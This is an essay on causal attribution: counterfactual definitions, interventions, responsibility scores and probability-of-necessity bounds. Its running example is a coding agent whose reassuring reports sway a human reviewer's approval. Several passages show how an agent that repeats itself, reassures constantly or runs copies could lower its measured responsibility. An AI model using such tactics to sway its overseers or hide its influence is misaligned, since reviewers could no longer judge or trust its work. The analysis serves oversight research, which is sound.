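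Under the 2025 definition, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if, in some structural simplification of the model, Y might have had a different value had X been different. We simplify a model by deleting arrows between variables. We can delete an arrow only if this leaves no other route from the first variable to the second. The second variable's equation then returns every value it could have returned for any value of the first. The actual values of the equation's remaining inputs must still guarantee the second variable's actual value.

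In the two-tab case, we can delete the arrow from O to B. A reassuring report still guarantees a credence of 0.8. With no report, the reviewer's credence might be 0.4 or 0.7, so she might have rejected the change. The report is therefore a cause. The summary isn't a cause, because deleting that arrow cuts it off from the decision, and with the arrow in place the decision doesn't depend on it. If two reports are each enough, we can delete the arrow from one, and the decision might then have gone differently without the other. Each report is then a cause by itself, as in the original Halpern–Pearl version.

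This is a weak kind of dependence. Beckers accepts that it only means a different report *possibly might* have led to a different decision. He treats simplified models as less normal the more arrows they lose, which ranks them by plausibility but doesn't give a number. A company could use his definition to establish that the report was a cause, but not to measure how much it influenced the decision.

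Halpern and Pass try to restate the Halpern–Pearl definition without structural equations. In their version, A causes B if both are true and there is another true claim C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also be minimal, meaning that no weaker claim would meet these conditions. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's theory of similar worlds, and A can be a complicated claim about what somebody believes.

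The new definition's verdicts depend on which further truths we may use. If these must be conjunctions of simple facts about the variables, such as "the summary was unopened", the new definition agrees with the modified version in every structural causal model. If we allow "or" without restriction, unrelated events count as causes. Suppose it rained on Tuesday. Then the statement "it rained or the reviewer rejected the change" is true. Had it not rained and the statement still been true, the reviewer would have rejected the change. The rain therefore counts as a cause of the approval, and the same argument works for anything else that happened. Halpern and Pass therefore restrict the use of "or", but they also show that different restrictions give different verdicts about Bob and the bomb.

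Their version also permits the backward reasoning that Lewis rejected. If the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which Suzy doesn't throw either, then Billy's throw becomes a cause of the shattering. Likewise, if the closest world with a plain report is one with a stricter reviewer, we could wrongly attribute the reviewer's effect to the agent's reassurance. We can prevent this by also holding the background conditions fixed. The definition therefore covers more kinds of claim than the modified version, but it requires the analyst to make more choices.

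### The same equations, different stories

Suppose the reviewer approves every change unless the security scanner raises an alarm, and she ignores an alarm if the agent has told her it is false. The scanner raises no alarm, but the agent's report still tells her that any alarm would be false, and she approves. This case has the same structural equations as the one with two sufficient reports.

| | Two sufficient reports | An alarm nobody raised |
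|---|---|---|
| P | The coding agent reassures her | The scanner raises no alarm |
| Q | The security agent reassures her | The agent tells her that any alarm is false |
| Rule | Approve if P or Q | Approve if P or Q |
| On Tuesday | P and Q are both true | P and Q are both true |

In the story with two reports, the security agent's report seems to have contributed to the approval. In the story about the alarm, the agent's assurance seems to have done nothing, since there was no alarm to dismiss. But a definition that uses only the equations and the actual values has to treat Q the same way in both stories. Q is a cause in both under the original version and each of Beckers's definitions, and part of a joint cause in both under the modified version.

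We can separate the stories by adding a variable. Let D be true if the scanner raises an alarm and the reviewer dismisses it because of the agent's assurance. The rule becomes "approve if P or D". On Tuesday D is false. If we hold D at false and suppose the scanner had raised an alarm, the reviewer would have rejected the change. P now satisfies AC2 alone, so P and Q together are no longer minimal. Q doesn't satisfy AC2 alone, because without the assurance there would still have been no alarm. So the assurance is no longer part of a cause, although the reviewer responds to the scanner and the agent as she did before. The verdict under Beckers's 2025 definition changes too. Once D is in the model, the assurance affects the decision only through D, and no permitted deletion makes the decision depend on the assurance.

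One could reply that D describes a real fact that the smaller model left out. In the story with two reports, a variable like D would mean that the reviewer relied on the security agent only if the coding agent was silent. That would be false, because she read both reports. O also adds a real fact. A model of the two-tab case with only the report, the summary and the decision would treat the two documents as equals, whereas O records that she read only one. This reply is good when someone can check the extra facts. The review tool can log which tab she opened, but not which of two reports persuaded her if she read both within a minute, and the verdict may depend on that.

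It is also hard to know when to stop adding detail. Halpern, in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding variables can switch a verdict between yes and no indefinitely, even if the relations among the original variables stay the same. Beckers found a smaller instability in his own earlier work. Suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Under Beckers's earlier definition, her inaction correctly doesn't count as a cause of the shattering, but it does count if someone adds the obvious fact that her rock would have hit only if her aim had been accurate. His 2025 definition handles this addition correctly, but not D.

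### What counts as normal

Hitchcock and Halpern reply to the alarm story by adding information about normality, which the equations leave out. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) notes that the Halpern–Pearl definition includes nothing about normality. Hitchcock distinguishes a variable's default values, which it takes if nothing intrudes, from its other values. Halpern and Hitchcock then rank whole situations by how normal they are. A situation can show that AC2 holds only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

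We can show that the assurance contributed to the approval only by imagining that the scanner raised an alarm. If alarms are unusual, that situation is less normal in this respect than what happened on Tuesday, so we can't use it, and the assurance is no longer a cause. We can show that the two reports caused the approval only by imagining that neither agent sent one. If silence is the default, we can use that situation, and the reports still count. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes. The more normal the situation used to show that something is a cause, the better a cause it is.

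However, "normal" can mean frequent, permitted or functioning as designed. Suppose the agent sends a reassuring report with 95% of its changes. If "normal" means frequent, a plain report is less normal than a reassuring one, so comparing the two can't show that the reassurance caused anything. Neither can a comparison with no report, if the agent hardly ever stays silent. Under this definition, an agent could make its influence disappear simply by reassuring people all the time. If "normal" means permitted and the company forbids agents to argue for their own changes, a plain report is more normal and the influence reappears, even though the reviewers respond to reports in the same way in both cases.

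Halpern and Hitchcock can fairly answer that people's causal judgments depend on norms, so a theory of those judgments should too. This answer is much less helpful to a company that wants to measure influence before deciding whether the agent misbehaved.

### Responsibility and blame

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the yes-or-no definition into a score. The degree of responsibility of a cause is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. An event that isn't a cause scores 0.

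Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive. For one supporter's vote to be decisive, five of the others would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second.

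If two reports are each enough for an approval, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because we have to remove one before the decision depends on the other. In the two-tab case, the agent's report scores 1. We hold the summary at "unopened", which is its actual value, so we change nothing and k is 0. The reviewer would have approved without the report in both cases, but the score is twice as high in the two-tab case. A company that takes a responsibility of 1 to mean the reviewer wouldn't have approved without the report would be wrong about that case.

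Suppose the agent sends the same reassurance three times, in its report, in a chat message and in a comment on the code. Any one of them would have been enough. Each becomes decisive only if we remove the other two, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. A single message would have scored 1, and ten copies would score 1/10 each. If the company scores each message separately and looks for high scores, it will miss the agent that repeats itself most.

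One remedy is to score the agent instead of its messages. If one variable represents everything the agent sent, changing that variable changes the decision, and the agent scores 1 however often it repeated itself. But this requires us to know which messages belong together. Suppose a second firm's agent also sends one report that would have been enough alone. That report scores 1/4 if each of the four messages has its own variable, whereas both firms score 1/2 if each agent has one variable. So when messages are scored separately, the first agent's repetition lowers its competitor's score as well as its own. The first firm could also run three copies of its agent and have each send one report, and the company would have to decide whether these were one agent or three. Until someone decides this, the score fails the test of harmless redescription.

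Responsibility also ignores what the agent expected. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the agent's expected responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

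Suppose the coding agent thought its report had a 0.75 probability of being the only one and a 0.25 probability of being one of three, each sufficient alone. Its degree of blame is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.83. We can ask human marksmen what they believed, but it is less clear how to find these probabilities for an AI agent. An agent that wrongly expected many other reports would also get less blame for the same conduct, unless we used the probabilities it should have had.

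Beckers proposes a degree of responsibility that relies more heavily on probabilities. Its first term is how much the agent expected its action to raise the probability of the outcome, compared with the action that would have made the outcome least likely. The second term, which he multiplies by an adjustable weight, is the increase in the probability that the action would *cause* the outcome.

Suppose the coding agent almost always sends a report, the security agent seldom does, and the reviewer approves if she gets at least one. The coding agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the security agent sending a report, so it expects its own report to raise the chance of approval from 0.1 to 1. The security agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the coding agent sending one, so it expects its own report to raise the chance only from 0.95 to 1. If both send reports, the first term is 0.9 for the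 coding agent and 0.05 for the security agent, while the second term is the same for both. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each report 1/2, because it counts changes without weighting them by probability.

Beckers points out that this fits experiments discussed by Kirfel and Lagnado. When either of two actions would have been enough to cause the outcome, people gave more responsibility to the person who had acted typically. That is awkward for the idea that normal behaviour should count for less. If "normal" means frequent, that idea can exclude an agent that habitually gives reassurance from the list of causes, whereas Beckers's measure ranks the same agent as the most responsible.

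### Finding every cause

To compare everyone who may have contributed to an approval, we need a complete list of its causes, which can take a great deal of computation to produce. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proven results. On the modified version, checking a single candidate is D₁ᴾ-complete. In effect, we have to find a suitable W and x′ for the candidate and prove that no smaller candidate would do. On the original version, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, which computer scientists think is harder still. Each W we try has to pass part (b) for every selection of the remaining variables. Reyd and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete, which fits candidates with only one variable, since there is no smaller candidate to rule out.

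Earlier exact methods were mostly limited to variables with two values and looked for a single cause. Reyd and colleagues offer faster, approximate methods that can handle more values and random outcomes but may miss some causes. Woydt and colleagues present an algorithm that provably lists every actual cause under the modified version. It starts from the opposite outcome, here a rejection, and works backwards through the equations to find the combinations of values that would have produced it. It then takes sets of variables that could affect the outcome, splits each into a possible cause and variables to hold fixed, and discards any possible cause that contains a smaller cause.

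The search can still become very large. Each variable upstream of the decision can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left alone. The number of checks can grow in proportion to 3ᵃ, where a is the number of upstream variables, and 3¹⁴ is about 4.8 million. Woydt and colleagues reduce the number of checks by skipping sets that cannot contain a new cause. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, the algorithm finished on all 390 randomly generated test models, which had between 3 and 15 two-valued variables, but it ran out of memory at 16 variables. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations of values, so doubling the memory would allow roughly one more variable.

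That is enough for all the versions of the approval case above, at least if we simplify the credences. It isn't enough for a long exchange between an agent and a reviewer if each message and each change in her credence needs its own variable. An analyst could combine messages to make the model smaller, but this can change the verdicts and the responsibility scores.

Woydt and colleagues also assume that someone has already supplied the complete model. Reyd and colleagues' basic method needs only a rule to guide the search and a way to find out whether the outcome would still occur after a given intervention. For software, a simulator or a repeated run can often provide that answer, but neither is available for Tuesday's reviewer.

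## Can a message or a belief be intervened on?

In a structural causal model, an analyst can set any variable to any value by replacing its equation, even if nobody could make the same change to a real report or reviewer. The philosopher James Woodward takes that difference seriously in *Making Things Happen* (2003), because he thinks people want to know about causes mainly so that they can change things. On his account, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y or its probability. "Reassurance raises approvals" is then a claim about how an experiment would turn out, and the claim is unclear unless the experiment is clearly specified.

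### What counts as an intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, which Woodward worked out partly with Hitchcock. A variable I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- M1: I alone determines the value of X, which stops responding to its usual causes.
- M2: I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
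- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be the report and Y the reviewer's decision. The company's lottery meets M1 because it takes the choice of report away from the agent. It would fail M2 if the review tool put an "experimental" banner on reassuring reports, since the banner could sway reviewers by itself. If a manager instead chose the reports by hand and sent the reassuring ones to strict reviewers, the reviewers' strictness would affect both the choice of report and the decision, which would violate M3. M4 would fail if swapping the report also hid the test summary. A company that avoids these problems can intervene on a whole report.

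None of the four conditions refers to whether X affects Y, so Woodward can use them to define that relation without circularity. They do rely on other causal facts, so he gives up Lewis's hope of explaining causation in non-causal terms.

Woodward doesn't need Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity, because his conditions on an intervention already fix what changes and what stays the same. Both philosophers reject reasoning backwards from a plain report to a lenient reviewer, because Lewis's small miracle and Woodward's intervention each give the report a history unconnected to the reviewer's strictness. They also agree that an agent's silence about a bug can cause an approval, since the reviewer's decision would change if someone made the agent mention the bug.

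Lewis's account and the interventionist account can disagade when an alternative is described loosely. Suppose Tuesday's report was strongly reassuring and the reviewer approved. Would she have approved if the report had been reassuring? On Lewis's account, the answer is automatically yes, because the actual world is the closest world to itself. On the interventionist account, the answer is yes only if she would have approved after every report that counts as reassuring, and a milder one might not have persuaded her.

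Woodward also distinguishes a cause's total effect from its effect along one route. Suppose reassurance raises the reviewer's credence by 0.2 but also makes her suspicious, which lowers it by 0.2. Under the definitions in Van der Galiën's (2018) thesis, also called *Making Things Happen*, reassurance is a contributing cause of her credence but not a total cause. Changing the reassurance alone leaves her credence the same, but changing it while holding her suspicion fixed would change her credence.

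Woodward's definition of actual cause uses these routes. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both values are actual and, along at least one route from X to Y, an intervention on X would change Y while Y's direct causes off that route stay at their actual values. In the two-tab review, where the summary stays unopened, the report is a cause under this definition, as it is under Halpern and Pearl's. For cases with two sufficient reports, Woodward has a wider version in which the off-route causes may also take other values, provided those values would not have changed the actual outcome. Each report is then a cause, as it is under Halpern and Pearl's original definition.

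"Holding fixed" seems less like a trick when it is read as a step in an experiment. The encyclopedia compares it to work on backup genes. A geneticist who suspects that a second gene takes over when the first fails can switch off the second and then vary the first. Similarly, a company could lock the second tab and then vary the report.

### Which part of the report did the work?

The lottery shows that a particular reassuring report gets 30 percentage points more approvals than a particular plain one. People usually want to make a more general claim, such as that reassurance has this effect. But adding reassurance to a report means adding words, which also change its content, its length and how confident it sounds.

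Spirtes and Scheines explain the problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example about diet. Total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person with a medium total may have high LDL and low HDL, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or low LDL and high HDL, which gives a probability of 0.1. The other figures in the example imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so bringing someone's total to medium has no single effect on their risk. It could make them much safer or much worse off, depending on the resulting mix of LDL and HDL.

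Reassurance may be the same kind of variable. Suppose the company writes four versions of the report, with or without a claim that everything was checked, and in neutral or confident wording. The invented approval rates are:

| | Neutral wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| No claim of checking | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claim of checking | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The plain report is at the top left and the reassuring one at the bottom right. A "moderately reassuring" report could be either of the other two, so its effect compared with the plain report is 0.05 or 0.20. If one team ran a trial with confident wording and another with claims of checking, they would report different effects of moderate reassurance, and both would be correct. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in a randomised trial would reveal the ambiguity. Adding reviewers wouldn't help either. *Well Defined Interventions and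 Causal Variable Choice* notes that in the cholesterol case the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error, because the fault lies in the choice of variable.

Some coarse variables are harmless. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk of heart disease 0.3 when total cholesterol is medium, regardless of how much of it is HDL. Total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that depends only on HDL. Similarly, if the two middling reports had got equal approval rates, the company could have described the effect of moderate reassurance on approvals without ambiguity. It might still have needed to distinguish between the reports when studying how long reviewers spend on the code.

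Varying factors one at a time can show which ones affect an agent's behavior. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used this method to test AI agents in a simple maze, where a reward lay to the left or right and the type of floor always matched its position. Two agents looked competent, each going left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. One agent still went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there. The other did so with probability 0.536, because it had been following the floor.

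The four-way table applies the same experiment to a report. Confident wording adds 0.05 without the claim of checking and 0.10 with it. The claim adds 0.20 in neutral wording and 0.25 in confident wording. So the effect of tone depends on the rest of the report, and there is no unique way to divide the combined 0.30 between tone and claim.

Some features of a text cannot be changed independently. "This is safe" and "this is probably safe" differ in both apparent confidence and meaning. Déletang and colleagues note that variables should be logically independent if an analyst wants to be able to intervene on them in any combination. A maze can have either floor with either reward position, but no sentence can express both doubt and certainty about the same point.

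Social scientists who use text as an experimental treatment assign whole documents, but they usually want to know the effect of some feature of the documents. To estimate that effect, they have to assume that the other features either don't vary with the one of interest or don't affect readers. Using fifty reassuring reports instead of one helps because the quirks of any one wording tend to average out, but it doesn't remove the effect of anything that always accompanies reassurance. If all fifty are longer than their plain counterparts, the measured effect still includes any effect of length, and padding the plain reports gives reviewers something else to react to.

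A company can avoid much of this by intervening on the agent's policy, which it can change through the agent's instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension of the theory in which an intervention gives a variable a probability distribution instead of a single value. The company could randomly assign reviews to two versions of the agent, one instructed that it may vouch for its work and one instructed not to. Each version produces its own distribution of reports, and the difference in approvals is well defined even if nobody can define reassurance. Splitting one wording into two near-identical ones doesn't change the average, because the two share the original's probability. The result doesn't show whether tone or content caused the difference, and it may change when the company updates the agent.

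### Can anyone change just one belief?

The company can choose which report a reviewer sees, but it can't directly set how strongly she believes something. It can only give her something to read, hear or think about, which will usually change more than one belief.

Suppose a change is safe only if it has no security flaw and won't corrupt any data. The reviewer thinks the probability that it has no security flaw is 0.6. If she is consistent, her credence that the change is safe can't be above 0.6, so raising it to 0.8 also means raising her credence that there is no security flaw to at least 0.8. Now suppose she must refer a change to a specialist whenever she thinks a security flaw is more than 30% likely. Her belief about security flaws then affects her decision separately from her belief that the change is safe, so M4 fails.

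Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. A soft intervention affects a variable without removing the influence of its usual causes, so it fails M1. For example, giving people random amounts of extra income leaves their wages in place. A report is also soft, because it adds to whatever the reviewer already thought of the change.

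Soft interventions can still be informative. The encyclopedia describes work by Frederick Eberhardt and Scheines on what researchers can learn from them, provided they are uncorrelated with the variable's usual causes. Assigning interventions by lottery meets that requirement. Fat-handedness is a more serious problem. Suppose a full test log and a friendly note from a senior engineer would each bring reviewers to a credence of 0.8. After the log 80% approve, but after the note 90% do, because the note also suggests that they won't take the blame alone. The effect of "a credence of 0.8" is then as ambiguous as the effect of medium cholesterol.

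A more radical objection applies even to a perfectly precise experimenter. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* considers mental states that supervene on physical ones, meaning that they can't change unless the physical states do. In our example, a brain state realises the reviewer's credence and causes her finger to move as she clicks "approve". To intervene on the credence with respect to the movement, we would have to change the credence independently of the brain state. Supervenience makes that impossible, so no such intervention exists.

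The answer depends on which version of Woodward's theory we use. Baumgartner finds that causation requires a possible intervention under the 2003 definition, so it is false that the credence causes the click, and the belief's contribution to the decision is zero. In 2008 Woodward wrote instead that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions associated with it are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. On that version there is no contribution to measure, and entering a zero in the company's spreadsheet would be an error.

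An intervention can be well defined even if nobody could carry it out. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if someone did. The encyclopedia contrasts this with turning a raven into a lizard, a change we have no coherent idea of. Setting one credence while holding every related belief fixed seems closer to the raven case, at least until someone specifies which other beliefs would change with it.

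### Three ways round the problem

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that a property can have effects of its own even though it supervenes on another. Under his revised conditions, when we intervene on X, we needn't hold fixed the variables tied to X by definition or supervenience, because that requirement would make no sense. Changing the credence and its brain state together is therefore an acceptable intervention. This seems right, since otherwise almost nothing outside fundamental physics would cause anything. But the question is still open. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest version so far of the argument against mental causes, then propose a new way to overcome it.

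The exemption covers the brain state, and perhaps the logical link between "safe" and "no security flaw", but not the reviewer's expectation that a senior colleague will share the blame. The engineer's note changed both that expectation and her credence, and the two are not connected by definition.

One could instead use a broader variable, such as the reviewer's whole view of the change, so that changing several beliefs together counts as one intervention. But broad variables are more ambiguous, because a favourable view built on test results may lead to different decisions from one built on trust in a colleague. Experiments can at least show whether a variable is broad enough to be changed on its own and narrow enough that its effect doesn't depend on how it was changed. The company could bring reviewers to the same credence with several kinds of evidence and compare their approval rates.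 If the rates agree, the credence is a usable variable for predicting approvals, but the rates for the log and the note differ.

The third approach is to randomise the evidence without setting the belief directly. In the company's lottery, switching from a plain report to a reassuring one raises both the average credence and the approval rate by 0.3. If the report affects decisions only through credence, we can estimate the effect of credence on approval by dividing the change in the approval rate by the change in credence. The ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so each extra 0.1 of credence raises the approval rate by 10 percentage points. Economists call this method instrumental variables estimation.

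The method depends heavily on the assumption that the report affects approval only through belief. Suppose the reassuring report also opens the review tool with "approve" already ticked, which leads another 10% of reviewers to approve. Approvals now rise by 0.4 while credence still rises by 0.3, so the ratio is about 1.33. An analyst who didn't know about the tick would overstate the effect of belief by a third and couldn't detect the error from the approval and credence figures alone.

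Instead of using the ratio, the company can measure the report's effects on credence and on decisions as two separate outcomes. Both effects are well-defined once the company has specified the reports, because it intervenes only on the report. It would then know how much the agent changed beliefs and decisions, but not how much of the change in decisions came through the change in beliefs. It probably doesn't need to know that to assign responsibility for a release or to decide whether to worry about future reviews.

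### What the credence is

A belief has to be measurable even when it is treated only as an outcome. So far, the approval case has taken the reviewer's credence as given. In practice, it could be measured from what she says, what she is disposed to do, or the state of her brain, and these measurements can differ.

The easiest way to measure a reviewer's belief is to ask her for the probability that the code is safe. If she loses money in proportion to the square of the gap between her answer and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), she minimises her expected loss by stating her real credence. But knowing that money depends on her answer may lead her to reread the code more carefully, and even an unpaid question may prompt her to form an opinion she wouldn't otherwise have had. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a related problem. Asking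 people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may itself push them towards saying yes, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests.

The company can check whether asking reviewers for their credences changes their decisions by asking only some of them, chosen at random. Suppose reassurance raises approvals from 0.50 to 0.80 among reviewers who aren't asked, but only from 0.45 to 0.65 among those who are. Asking has cut the effect of reassurance from 0.30 to 0.20, perhaps because it made people stop and think. The company then has credences only from the group that the question affected, and no direct measurement for the other group. If the two groups' approval rates match, that is some evidence that asking was harmless, though it could still have changed beliefs without changing decisions.

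If a belief is a disposition to act, the company can infer it from the reviewer's choices. Suppose she approves a release whenever the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss, and a bad release would hurt her four times as much as a good one would help her. She then approves only if her credence that the release is good is at least 0.8, so the company can infer that credence from an approval. This inference works only if the agent's report didn't change the stakes she perceives. If the report persuades her that nobody will blame her, a bad release may seem to hurt her only as much as a good one helps, and her threshold drops to 0.5. She could then approve at a credence of 0.5, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent had raised it to at least 0.8. Carroll and colleagues note how hard it is to draw clean boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system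 itself, although a causal model needs them as separate variables.

The company should also infer the credence from choices other than the approval it wants to explain. If "she believed it was safe" only means "she approved", her belief can't cause her approval, because nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself.

Defining the credence as a brain state avoids relying on the reviewer's words or choices, but nobody can read a probability for "this change is safe" from a human brain. The option is more realistic if the overseer is an AI system. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that could rewind an agent to an earlier moment, alter something and run it forward again. They note that it is also possible to intervene directly on an agent's internal state. An engineer could therefore change a machine reviewer's internal state and see whether its decision changed. The engineer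 would still have to show that the altered state was the machine's estimate of safety and not, say, its general readiness to agree.

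## Can the agent's effect in a single case be known?

We earlier estimated a 0.375 chance that Tuesday's approval depended on the agent giving reassurance rather than a plain report. That estimate relies on the company's lottery and on an unchecked assumption that each reviewer has a fixed bar for approval and that these bars are evenly spread. Without the assumption, the lottery gives only a range, and running it for longer doesn't narrow that range to a single number.

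Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the quantity behind that figure, which they call the probability of necessity (PN). It is the chance that the outcome would have failed without the cause, given that both occurred. If the alternative to reassurance is no report at all, then:

PN = P(C[none] = reject | R = reassuring, C = approve)

C[none] is the decision the reviewer would have made if an intervention had set R to none. The terms after the vertical line restrict the probability to cases like Tuesday's, in which the reviewer read a reassuring report and approved the change. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a reviewer who got no report and rejected the change would have approved it after reading a reassuring one. That probability would be relevant to an agent choosing whom to reassure, but a company assigning responsibility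 for Tuesday's approval needs the probability of necessity.

### What the lottery allows

There are four possible types of reviewer: those who would approve with or without a reassuring report, those who would approve only with one, those who would approve only without one, and those who would reject either way. Let s be the share who would approve only with a reassuring report. In the lottery, 80% of reviewers who got a reassuring report approved, so the share who would approve either way is 0.8 − s. Of those who got no report, 40% approved, so the share who would approve only without one is 0.4 − (0.8 − s), or s − 0.4. The remaining 0.6 − s would reject either way.

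No share can be negative, so s lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Tuesday's reviewer belongs to the 80% who approve after reassurance, and the chance that she would not have approved without it is s/0.8. This chance, the probability of necessity, is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75.

The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. If p is the approval rate with the cause and q is the rate without it, and a lottery decides who gets which, then:

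max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

Tian and Pearl obtained these limits by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under a set of constraints. They showed that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more data or stronger assumptions. Two populations of reviewers, one at each end of the range, show why.

| Response | Nobody suspicious | Some suspicious |
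|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Approves only if reassured | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Approves only if not reassured | 0 | 0.2 |
| Never approves | 0.2 | 0 |
| Approval rate if reassured | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Approval rate with no report | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Both populations are consistent with the results of any experiment in which the company gives each reviewer one report or none. A larger lottery would estimate 0.8 and 0.4 more precisely, but it could not show which population is the real one, because those values are the same in both columns. The agent's effect still differs between the two. Reassurance changes 40% of decisions if no reviewers are suspicious, but 80% of decisions if some are, moving 60% towards approval and 20% away from it.

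If the alternative is a plain report, which has an approval rate of 0.5, the range is 0.375 to 0.625. The earlier figure was the lowest value the lottery allowed. Reducing three kinds of report to two also loses some information. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives explicit bounds for causes and outcomes with more than two values.

Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for legal responsibility. The relative risk is p/q, and the lower limit on PN is 1 − q/p, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above 0.5. When reassurance is compared with no report, the ratio is exactly 2, which is not quite enough to show that the approval "more likely than not" depended on the agent. But as Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation*, a low ratio doesn't clear the agent. When reassurance is compared with a plain report,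 the ratio is only 1.6, but PN could still be as high as 0.625.

### Reviewers whom reassurance puts off

The usual way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity. In the approval case, this means that no reviewer would approve without reassurance but reject with it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. Under monotonicity, the third row of the table must be zero, and PN is exactly 0.5.

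The model with bars assumes monotonicity. In that model, reassurance raises every reviewer's credence, and a higher credence never turns an approval into a rejection. But a real reviewer who would have approved a change that arrived without comment may read "everything is thoroughly checked and safe", wonder why the agent is so keen to tell her, and reject the change because of the reassurance.

Suspicion of this kind raises the probability of necessity. If reassurance puts off 20% of reviewers, it has to win over 60% to raise the approval rate by 40 percentage points. A company that assumes monotonicity, meaning that reassurance puts off no one, is therefore choosing the lowest probability of necessity consistent with its lottery results, which favors the agent's supplier.

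Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, which is false if reassurance lowers the approval rate overall. Tian and Pearl add a check that uses both logs and an experiment. Under monotonicity, the overall approval rate in the logs must lie between the two experimental rates. In the earlier logs, where the agent aimed reassurance at strict reviewers, reviewers approved 74% of changes, which is between the lottery's 50% for plain reports and 80% for reassuring ones. But passing these checks proves little, because a population with suspicious reviewers can pass them too.

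### Ways to narrow the range

Combining the lottery with the logs can show more than either can alone. Suppose both cover the same kind of reviewer, and the alternative to reassurance is a plain report. Based on the lottery, about 500 of the 1,000 reviewers in the logs would have approved if all of them had received plain reports. The 500 who did receive plain reports gave 400 approvals. So only about 100 of the 500 who received reassurance would have approved after a plain report, but 340 of them approved. At least about 240 of those approvals must have depended on the reassurance.

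PN is therefore at least 240/340, or about 0.71, and could be as high as 1. The earlier calculation, which used the bars, gave 0.71 as the exact value. Here 0.71 is a minimum, and it requires no assumption about how reviewers decide. The company can show that an approval from these logs more likely than not depended on the reassurance, even though the lottery alone couldn't show that for a reviewer picked at random.

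Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, with invented numbers, about a man who died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer can say that the drug makes little difference. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users died and 28 in 1,000 non-users. By the same counting as before, the experiment implies 28 deaths if 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users had all not taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without it. PN is therefore 1, although the experiment alone shows only that it is at least 0.125.

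The company can also use what it knows about the reviewers. Suppose half are junior and half are senior. Juniors approve 100% of the time after reassurance and 10% without a report. Seniors approve 60% of the time after reassurance and 70% without a report. The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.4. But if Tuesday's reviewer was junior, PN is exactly 0.9, and if she was senior, it is between 0 and 0.5. Even if nobody recorded which she was, a formula from Dawid and colleagues narrows the original range to between 0.56 and 0.75. Monotonicity is also false here, since reassurance makes seniors approve less often.

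Information about intermediate steps helps less. Dawid and colleagues describe an aspirin trial in which 30% of people recovered with the drug and 12% without, so the probability that one person's recovery depended on the aspirin is between 0.6 and 1. In one version, they add data on an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect, which lowers the upper limit to 0.76. This kind of information never changes the lower limit. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) generalises the approach by adding any knowledge of the causal structure to the linear programme as further constraints.

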